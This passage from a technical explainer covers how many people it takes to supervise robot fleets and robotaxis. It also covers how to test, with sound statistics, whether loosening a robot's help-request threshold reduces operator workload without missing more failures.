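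The people in that system still have to reset scenes, and this work can grow as robots improve. The problem is easier to see in the set-up described in *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where two people supervise twelve robots but do different jobs. A teleoperator stays in one place and uses a virtual-reality headset to control whichever robot needs help. A floor operator walks among the robots, watches them, resets the scenes and presses a key on a portable keyboard when a robot should stop for a takeover. A model trained on these key presses can also call for takeovers.

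The division of labor spares the teleoperator from walking between robots and switching tasks. Zhai and colleagues also argue that it reduces training, because only one of the two people needs to learn skilled remote control, which can take weeks or months. The floor operator sees all the robots and learns where the policy tends to fail, then sets up those situations so that the teleoperator can demonstrate a recovery.

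Automation would relieve these two people unevenly, which a ratio of six robots per person doesn't show. Fewer takeovers would give the teleoperator more free time, but the floor operator would still have twelve robots to watch, and faster robots need more resets. In HELP's refrigerator task, where the robot puts a beaker in a refrigerator and closes the door, successful runs rose from 10 to 42 per hour over two rounds of retraining. Resets would also rise, though by less, because failed runs need them too.

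Success rates on HELP's four tasks reached 80–95%. The main experiments compared ways of training the policy with staffing held fixed, so they show that two people can run twelve robots, but not how much dividing the labour reduced either person's work.

### Remote assistance in commercial fleets

Driverless-car companies have the largest fleets with people on call, and some have published staffing figures. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* reports that Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles, a rule they have since loosened.

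Waymo's assistants take requests from a common pool, though, rather than each watching 43 cars. They give advice, which the car can reject, and return to the pool, usually within seconds. The fleet figure also includes any parked or charging cars.

Waymo's figures put an upper limit on how much help its cars get. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo gave over 400,000 rides a week, so remote assistants could have spent an average of at most about 106 seconds per ride, even if they were never idle. The true figure must be lower, but nobody outside the company knows by how much. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often people intervene, and all seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

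In the letters to Markey, Waymo writes that requests per mile have fallen materially and that it expects this to continue, with staffing to "change accordingly". The company therefore plans to have fewer assistants per mile as requests fall, so there is no reason to expect each assistant's shift to get lighter. Waymo also writes that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers. A raw count of requests would therefore greatly overstate how many answers people give, though assistants may have started looking at some requests before the cars resolved them.

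Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. The remaining requests are therefore mostly of a different kind, and an operator's experience from 2022 may be of limited use in answering them. These percentages don't show how far the total number of requests fell.

The replies also suggest that little of the switching delay comes from the network. Waymo's median one-way network delay is 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad, while the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds". Most of that time must be spent waiting for a free assistant, understanding the scene and entering an answer, so a faster connection would make little difference to workload.

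Requests can also arrive together, although the queueing model above assumes they don't. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that the spike in requests created a backlog. Some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

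Average workload doesn't show how long cars will wait when many ask for help at once. Suppose 1,000 cars ask at the same moment, 70 people answer, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The last car waits about seven minutes, even if those 70 people are idle for most of an ordinary day. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the jam looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) points out that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another, so assistants may have needed to free them in a particular order, which a first-come queue that treats each car separately can't do.

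A builder can prepare for such events by testing the request rule on a shared disturbance, such as a lighting failure that affects every robot in a warehouse. If a person confirms once that the lights have failed, the system could apply that answer to every robot with the same question, provided their local situations are similar enough.

### When requests become rare

Very rare requests can also be a problem, because an operator who has done nothing for over an hour may respond slowly or badly. If each of the thousand episodes lasts five minutes and the operator has one robot, loosening the threshold lengthens the average gap between requests from 36 minutes to 72.

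Psychologists have studied attention to rare signals, mostly in experiments without robots. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial in small steps and report its occasional double steps. They missed more double steps after the first half hour. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search cluttered images for target objects. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

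Those findings apply directly to people who have to spot failures themselves, such as HELP's floor operator. As a policy improves, failures become rarer and the person watching probably misses a larger share of them. Robot-gated systems avoid much of this problem because a chime announces each request. The operator still has to judge whether the robot needs help, however, and that judgement can suffer in the same way if most requests are false alarms.

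Complacency is a related problem, in which people stop checking a system because it has been reliable. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had people fly a simulated aircraft while automation monitored the engines. People whose automation was consistently reliable noticed far fewer of its failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. The effect appeared when they had other tasks to do at the same time, as operators who answer requests usually do. Something similar may have happened in Jiang and colleagues' tunnel study, where few people noticed the robot's first serious mistake late in one run.

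Loosening the threshold therefore has two opposite effects. It makes requests rarer, which may slow the operator's response, but it also makes each request more believable, since the share of warranted requests rises from 32% to 58% in the example. The old experiments don't settle which effect is larger for a learning robot. An engineer can find out by logging how long operators take to respond and how often they dismiss warranted requests, before and after each change.

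Giving one person several robots shortens the quiet periods. With ten robots, a 72-minute gap becomes about seven minutes. Some range of request rates probably keeps operators alert without making robots queue. A builder who adjusts only the threshold may leave that range without noticing. The random requests recommended earlier to guard against threshold drift would also help, because they give operators regular practice even when the robot rarely needs help.

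Practice matters for skill as well as alertness. Waymo retrains its assistants every six months and takes those who make a mistake off live work until they complete remedial training. Markey's office cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. The car should have been able to reject the bad advice, but it didn't.

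Companies also manage fatigue through breaks, though their schedules differ widely. May Mobility gives its assistants ten minutes off after every 75 minutes of work. Tesla's operators typically spend seven and a half hours in their seats, with two 15-minute breaks and a half-hour lunch. Aurora (2026) uses 12-hour day and night shifts for the people who assist its trucks. No company published evidence on how response time or accuracy changes over a shift, so there is no basis for choosing among these schedules.

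### Responding to the operator's current load

A system could measure how busy a person is and adjust the robot's behaviour to match. Aygun, Fu and colleagues, in *Online Human Workload Detection for Behavior Adaptation in Autonomous Robot Teammates*, estimated load from pupil size, which increases slightly with mental effort. Light affects pupils much more, so they first showed each person a virtual-reality screen that went from black to white and fitted a curve to the response. They then subtracted the size the curve predicted from the measured size and looked for peaks in the remainder. They set each person's threshold for high load at two standard deviations above the average of this signal during a practice task of increasing difficulty.

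Pairs of people then worked with two robots on a simulated space station. The people had to mark rock formations on a map and switch off damaged power tubes so that a robot could repair them. Normally, the robots patrolled and announced only which wing contained a damaged tube. Every 30 seconds, the system checked both people's load. If it was high for either person, a robot that found a damaged tube named the exact tube, waited beside it and reminded them. While it waited, it could miss new damage elsewhere.

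With these adaptive robots, the teams repaired 8.5 tubes on average instead of 4.5 and lost 9.2 instead of 12.2. Scores on the map task did not change significantly. The analysis covers 13 of the 24 pairs. The researchers excluded eight pairs because of technical problems and three because neither person's load ever crossed the threshold, so the robots never changed their behaviour.

The results show that the robots' helpful behaviour worked, but give little evidence that measuring load was necessary. The robots spent 80% of the time in the high-load mode, so always naming the damaged tube might have achieved much of the gain. Aygun and colleagues argue that robots that always waited by the tubes would have done worse because they would have stopped patrolling, but they didn't test this.

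These robots also communicated more when people were busy, instead of keeping quiet or standing still, which would be the obvious adaptation. Aygun and colleagues warn that standing still could start a vicious circle, because the person would have to take over the robot's monitoring, which would keep their load high and the robot inactive.

Raising the request threshold while the operator is busy carries a similar risk. Under the cost rule, if a request counts as 3 units instead of 1 and a missed failure still counts as 20, the robot should ask when the chance of failure is above 15% instead of 5%. For the improved robot in the thousand-episode example, applying the higher threshold throughout would cut requests from 140 to about 77 but raise missed failures from 5 to about 10. The operator would be less busy because the robot would be leaving more failures for someone to find later.

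Zoox reduces the demand for help instead. It tracks how busy its remote assistants are in real time and, if necessary, calls in more of them, moves sessions to another centre or takes robotaxis out of service. A warehouse could similarly pause a few robots when the queue grows. This reduces output somewhat, but the other robots can ask for help at the same level of risk as before.

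## Testing whether workload fell without a loss of safety

A company that pauses robots when the queue grows will log fewer requests that day, even though neither the robots nor the threshold has changed. Counting requests per attempted task corrects this distortion but not others, and every common measure misses something.

| Measure | What it shows | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Request rate | How often the robot interrupts people | Long takeovers, failures without a request |
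| Intervention ratio | Share of time steps under human control | Time spent watching, differences between operators |
| Autonomous success rate | What the policy can do alone | Whether the robot asks at the right moments |
| Combined success rate | How many tasks get done | How much human work that took |
| Missed failures | Failures without a request | Severity, failures nobody noticed |
| False alarms | Requests that nobody needed to answer | Failures the detector missed |
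| Detection delay | How quickly warnings come | Failures that never trigger a warning |

It also matters whether false alarms are counted by time step or by run, because a brief one takes up few steps but still interrupts someone. In *ARMADA*'s mug-hanging task, a simple detector that compares each moment with the most similar moments in the demonstrations raised no alarm on 94% of the time steps before a failure, but it raised a false alarm in 68% of successful runs.

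Detection delay is easy to misread. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) measures it from the start of the run, so an alarm two seconds after a mistake at second 50 looks slower than an alarm 15 seconds after a mistake at second 5. Runs without an alarm have no detection time, so missing the difficult failures can also improve a detector's average. In simulation, one established method usually raised its alarm only after an average successful run would have ended. The share of failures flagged early enough for help to arrive is a more useful measure.

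### A takeover ratio that fell without any requests

*Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes TIDE, a human-gated system that retrains a two-armed robot while it works. TIDE has no request threshold to loosen, yet the share of steps under human control fell during a session in which the robot inserted screwdriver bits into a holder.

The recorded runs lasted 21.6 minutes. The operator controlled the robot for 3.7% of that time, or about 48 seconds, but had to watch throughout. Measuring workload by the intervention ratio would therefore leave out nearly all of the operator's work.

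The log also leaves out runs that failed, timed out or stopped early, because TIDE keeps only those that a person confirms as successful. The ratio describes 41 successful runs. If the robot had begun to fail more often in ways the operator couldn't correct, the ratio would not have included those runs.

Gu and colleagues point out that the falling ratio doesn't measure autonomy or separate learning from other changes over time. For instance, the operator might have become more patient or started placing the parts in easier positions. The natural control would be the ratio from their comparison sessions, where the policy stayed fixed while people collected data, so learning couldn't explain a decline. However, they plot the ratio only for TIDE.

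The authors measured autonomy separately, with 20 runs per task from the same starting positions and no takeovers allowed. Both methods had learned before this test, since the fixed policy was retrained after its data collection. TIDE tied with the fixed-policy method on bit insertion and completed one or two more runs on each of the other three tasks. The authors call the two methods comparable, and 20 runs per task are too few to support a stronger conclusion.

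### Ratios of success to effort

It is tempting to combine success and workload in a single score. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, introduced the best-known one, return on human effort. For M people who help N robots, it is the expected value of

(M / N) × total reward / (1 + total human time).

In the experiments, each completed task earns a reward of 1, and human time is measured in hundreds of time steps. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when nobody helps.

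For Sirius-Fleet, Liu and colleagues use a normalised version, which is essentially success / (1 + effort), with effort as the share of the run that needs a person. Suppose a cautious threshold gives 98% success with 30% effort, and a looser one gives 90% success with 10% effort. The scores are

0.98 / 1.30 = 0.75 and 0.90 / 1.10 = 0.82.

The looser threshold scores higher than the cautious one, although failures rose from 2% to 10%. A robot that never asks for help and fails 20% of its tasks scores 0.80, which is also higher than the cautious threshold's score.

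The looser threshold has an even larger advantage under the original formula, because the 1 in the denominator becomes negligible once people have worked for a while. Over 1,000 runs of 100 steps each, without the factor M/N, the cautious threshold scores 3.3 (980/301) and the looser one 8.9 (900/101).

The Fleet-DAgger results contain a milder case. In a simulated task where a robot hand turns a cube, the algorithm with the highest return also dropped the cube more often than the alternatives. One variant that asked for very little help early on scored high despite completing few tasks, which Hoque and colleagues attribute to "erratic ratio calculations". The ratio is risky when used alone, but they also report successes, resets and idle time separately, and they mention that a safety-critical application might minimise violations instead.

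Clarification utility has the same form. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, use it for a simulated household robot that can ask what a person wants before it acts:

utility = accuracy / (1 + questions per step).

Under this formula, one extra question per step has to raise accuracy by 0.8 to keep the utility at 0.8, so 100 extra questions must prevent 80 errors. With the penalties used earlier (1 for a request, 20 for a missed failure), 100 requests are justified if they prevent 5 failures. With those penalties, the formula undervalues failures by a factor of 16. That may be acceptable when a failure means fetching the wrong cup. He and colleagues acknowledge that their formula penalizes every question equally, and they found that a version with high utility on several days had lower average accuracy than their best versions.

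A safer approach is to set a limit on failures first, and compare effort only among the thresholds that meet it.

### Scoring the failure detector

Accuracy scores for detectors can mislead in a similar way. *ARMADA* reports a weighted accuracy, which it prints as

detection rate × success rate + quiet rate × (1 − success rate).

The detection rate is the share of failed runs that trigger an alarm, and the quiet rate is the share of successful runs that don't. The weights are the wrong way round, because detection concerns failed runs. The standard weighting is

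detection rate × failure rate + quiet rate × success rate,

which equals the share of all runs that the detector classifies correctly. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* prints the same reversed weights. One could defend them as a way to emphasise rare failures, but that paper describes the measure as reflecting the true mix of successes and failures, which only the standard weighting does.

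The table applies both formulas to the improved robot from the thousand-episode example, which would fail in 5% of runs.

| Request rule | Detection rate | Quiet rate | Reversed weights | Standard weights | Cost per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old threshold | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 240 |
| Looser threshold | 80% | 97% | 81% | 96% | 269 |
| Always ask | 100% | 0% | 95% | 5% | 1,000 |
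| Never ask | 0% | 100% | 5% | 95% | 1,000 |

The reversed formula gives its highest score to a robot that asks for help in every run. Even with the weights corrected, the score is unsafe to use. Standard accuracy ranks a robot that never asks above the old threshold, because failures are so rare that missing all of them lowers the score by only five points. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, is 50% both for a robot that always asks and for one that never asks. It is 90% for the old threshold and 88.5% for the looser one. This ranking matches the one based on costs here, but it wouldn't for every pair of costs. Builders should report the two rates separately, along with the failure rate, so that readers can apply their own costs.

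### Old and new policy, old and new threshold

To find out why requests fell, an engineer can test both the old and new policies with both the old and new thresholds. These four combinations need only two sets of runs, one per policy. In each run, the robot works without help while a person watches with a stop button, and the system logs requests without acting on them. Since an unanswered request doesn't change what the robot does, the engineer can apply both thresholds to the same recordings.

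Liu and colleagues also applied Sirius-Fleet's warning tests to recordings of runs that a person had supervised throughout, but they compared the warnings with the moments when the person stepped in. This comparison measures agreement with an operator, who may take over when the robot would have been fine. Letting the run finish, where that is safe, gives a better label of whether the robot needed help.

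With the rates from the thousand-episode example, the four combinations look like this:

| Policy | Threshold | Requests | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 260 | 20 |
| Old | Looser | 184 | 40 |
| New | Old | 140 | 5 |
| New | Looser | about 69 | 10 |

Requests fell by 191. The better policy accounts for 115 to 120 of that drop and the looser threshold for the other 71 to 76, depending on which change is counted first. The old policy with the looser threshold misses 40 failures, so an engineer who has to withdraw the new policy must also restore the old threshold.

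If the detector changed as well, the engineer can score the recordings with both detectors, which makes eight combinations. For a fair comparison, the two detectors' thresholds should produce the same number of requests.

Starting both policies from the same scenes makes the comparison more precise and exposes failures that average success rates hide. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), a benchmark that changes the robot's surroundings during a task, compares 8,000 matched pairs of runs and reports how many cases succeeded under normal conditions but failed after the change. The same method can count the scenes where one policy succeeds and the other fails. Suppose the new policy succeeds in 25 of 200 scenes where the old one failed, and fails in 10 where the old one succeeded. A McNemar test, which uses only the scenes where the outcomes differ, gives a p-value of about 0.02, so the improvement is probably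 real. The ten new failures still need attention, because a detector trained on the old policy's mistakes may have had no similar examples in its training data.

Conditions also drift during a long day of testing, as lighting changes and grippers wear. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, recommends running the policies in random order within the same session, without telling the operator which one is running. He considers this the most useful part of his testing protocol.

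The engineer needs a second test to measure how much work people do and how many failures they prevent, because recordings can't show either. In this test, people answer the requests, and the old and new thresholds are assigned to shifts at random. The engineer should log all the time people spend on the robots, including watching and resetting them, and can add a NASA-TLX questionnaire after each shift.

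### Comparing missed failures at equal effort

Each threshold gives a number of requests and a number of missed failures. Lowering the threshold step by step through the recorded scores gives a curve of these pairs. Loosening the threshold moves the robot along the curve, towards fewer requests and more missed failures, while a better detector produces a lower curve.

The table shows points on two such curves for the improved robot, one for the current detector and one for a better detector. The current detector's scores follow the bell curves assumed earlier. When catching 90% of failures, the better detector raises false alarms on 3% of successes instead of 10%.

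| Requests per 1,000 runs | Missed failures, current detector | Missed failures, better detector |
|---|---|---|
| 286 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 140 | 5 | 1.6 |
| 77 | 10 | 5 |
| 50 | 16 | 10 |

A team that switched to the better detector and cut requests from 140 to 77 could truthfully report that missed failures stayed at about 5. But the curve shows that the same detector would have missed only 1.6 failures with 140 requests, so the team used the whole improvement to reduce requests. That may be sensible, but the team should choose it deliberately.

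Liu and colleagues follow this principle when they compare Sirius-Fleet with other systems at the same intervention ratio. The number of requests is a reasonable measure of effort if all requests take about the same time to answer. If rescues take much longer than false alarms, the horizontal axis should show operator minutes instead.

### How many runs a test needs

Robot experiments are usually too small to detect rare failures. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, covers 89 papers with real-robot experiments, 19 of which omit the number of runs. Among the papers that report runs per task or condition, the most common number is ten.

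Suppose a robot succeeds in all 20 runs of a test. If its true failure rate is f, the probability of 20 successes is (1 − f)²⁰. This falls to 5% when f is 14%, so the test can't rule out a failure rate of about one in seven. For n runs without a failure, the same calculation gives an upper limit close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% therefore takes about 300 runs without a failure, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000.

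When some runs fail, the survey recommends the Wilson interval. For s successes in n runs, its limits are

(2s + z² ± z√(4s(n − s)/n + z²)) / (2(n + z²)),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 190 successes in 200 runs, the interval is about 91% to 97%. The true failure rate could therefore be anywhere from 3% to 9%, a threefold range that matters a great deal when it determines the threshold.

*RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, gives similar figures for single tasks. When the success rate is near 50%, the uncertainty is about 30 percentage points in either direction after ten runs and about 10 after 100.

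The detection rate is harder to measure because only failed runs count toward it. If a robot fails in 5% of its runs, 200 runs yield about ten failures. A detector that catches all ten could still miss up to 26% of failures in the long run. To show that it misses less than 10%, the detector would have to catch 29 failures without a miss, which would take about 580 runs.

Comparing thresholds on the same recordings helps because the looser threshold misses every failure the old one misses, so the only uncertainty is how many more it misses. In the thousand-episode example, it missed 5 more failures and saved about 71 requests. If one missed failure is as bad as 20 requests, loosening is worthwhile only if it adds fewer than 3.6 missed failures per 1,000 runs. But 5 extra misses in 1,000 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1.6 to 11.7 per 1,000, so even a thousand fully observed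 runs can't settle whether loosening was worthwhile. At these rates, it would take about 8,000 runs.

Arkhangelskiy reaches a similar conclusion for success rates. Detecting a five-point difference takes 600 to 1,500 pairs of runs for each object. In some comparisons he needs only 25 to 30 runs because he tests the whole distribution of completion times instead of counting successes. This can show which policy is faster, but no analysis of completion times can reveal a rare collision that never happened during the test.

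### Reporting failures by severity

Suppose threshold A misses ten failed grasps, while threshold B misses four failed grasps and one collision. B misses half as many failures, but using the earlier severity weights (5 for a failed grasp and 1,000 for a collision), its misses total 1,020, compared with 50 for A.

Reports should give the count for each type of failure as well as the weighted total, because the weights are a judgement and one collision can outweigh all the other failures. *PhAIL* similarly distinguishes lost objects and safety stops, which no extra time could fix, from timeouts, where the run might still have succeeded. A request for help could have prevented either kind of failure, but a timeout usually wastes only time.

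A clean record is weak evidence that severe failures are rare. A thousand runs without a collision are still consistent with a rate of 0.3%, or three collisions per 1,000 runs. If each collision counts as 1,000 units, three total 3,000, compared with 140 for all of the improved robot's requests under the old threshold. The test therefore can't show that collisions matter less than the operator's workload. Loosening the threshold has to be justified some other way, such as by fixed limits on force and speed.

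### Fixing the decision rule in advance

An engineer who chooses the criteria after seeing the results can usually find some measure that improved. *CuraEval* (2026), a study of how to select training data for robots, shows how much the choice of test can matter. It first reported the best result from any saved version of each policy, using 50 runs per version. On one task, selecting the data appeared to raise the success rate from 76.7% to 86.7%. When only the final version was tested, with 200 runs, the success rate was 80.5% without selection and 79.5% with it. The two tests differed in several ways, so the results don't show which difference removed the gain.

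A rule for the threshold could look like this, if the builder allows missed failures in at most 1% of runs and watches 1,000 runs per test:

- **Tighten** if the current threshold misses more than 10 failures, or any severe one.
- **Loosen** if the looser threshold misses at most 4 failures, none of them severe, and its estimated total cost is lower.
- **Hold** in all other cases.

The rule tightens the threshold if the observed rate exceeds the limit, but deliberately requires 95% confidence that the true rate is below the limit before loosening it. With 5 missed failures in 1,000 runs, the upper confidence bound is 1.05%, which is slightly too high to loosen the threshold.

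A looser threshold with a true missed-failure rate of exactly 1% would pass the missed-failure check about 3% of the time, but one with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass only 44% of the time. With 3,000 runs, the cut-off becomes 20 missed failures, and the 0.5% threshold would pass 92% of the time. A small test therefore keeps many safe thresholds from being adopted, which wastes operators' time but doesn't endanger anyone.

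Repeating the test after every round gives an unsafe threshold more chances to pass. A threshold exactly at the limit has about a one-in-four chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Checking the results repeatedly during a single test causes the same problem. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) offers a sequential procedure that lets engineers stop a comparison of policies early without raising the overall error rate. The procedure can also use partial credit for incomplete tasks, which provides more information than success or failure alone. Partial credit can mislead safety decisions, however, because a robot that completes two of three steps and then drops a glass would score 67%.

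Testing also takes up people's time. If each run lasts five minutes, watching 1,000 runs takes 83 hours. By the earlier estimate, the looser threshold saves about 32 minutes of operator time per 1,000 runs, so it would take roughly 155,000 runs to save the time spent on the test. A fleet of 100 robots working around the clock would complete that many in five or six days, but a single robot would need about a year and a half. By then its policy would probably have changed several times, and each change would require a new test. For a single robot, keeping the old threshold and answering the extra requests may take less time.
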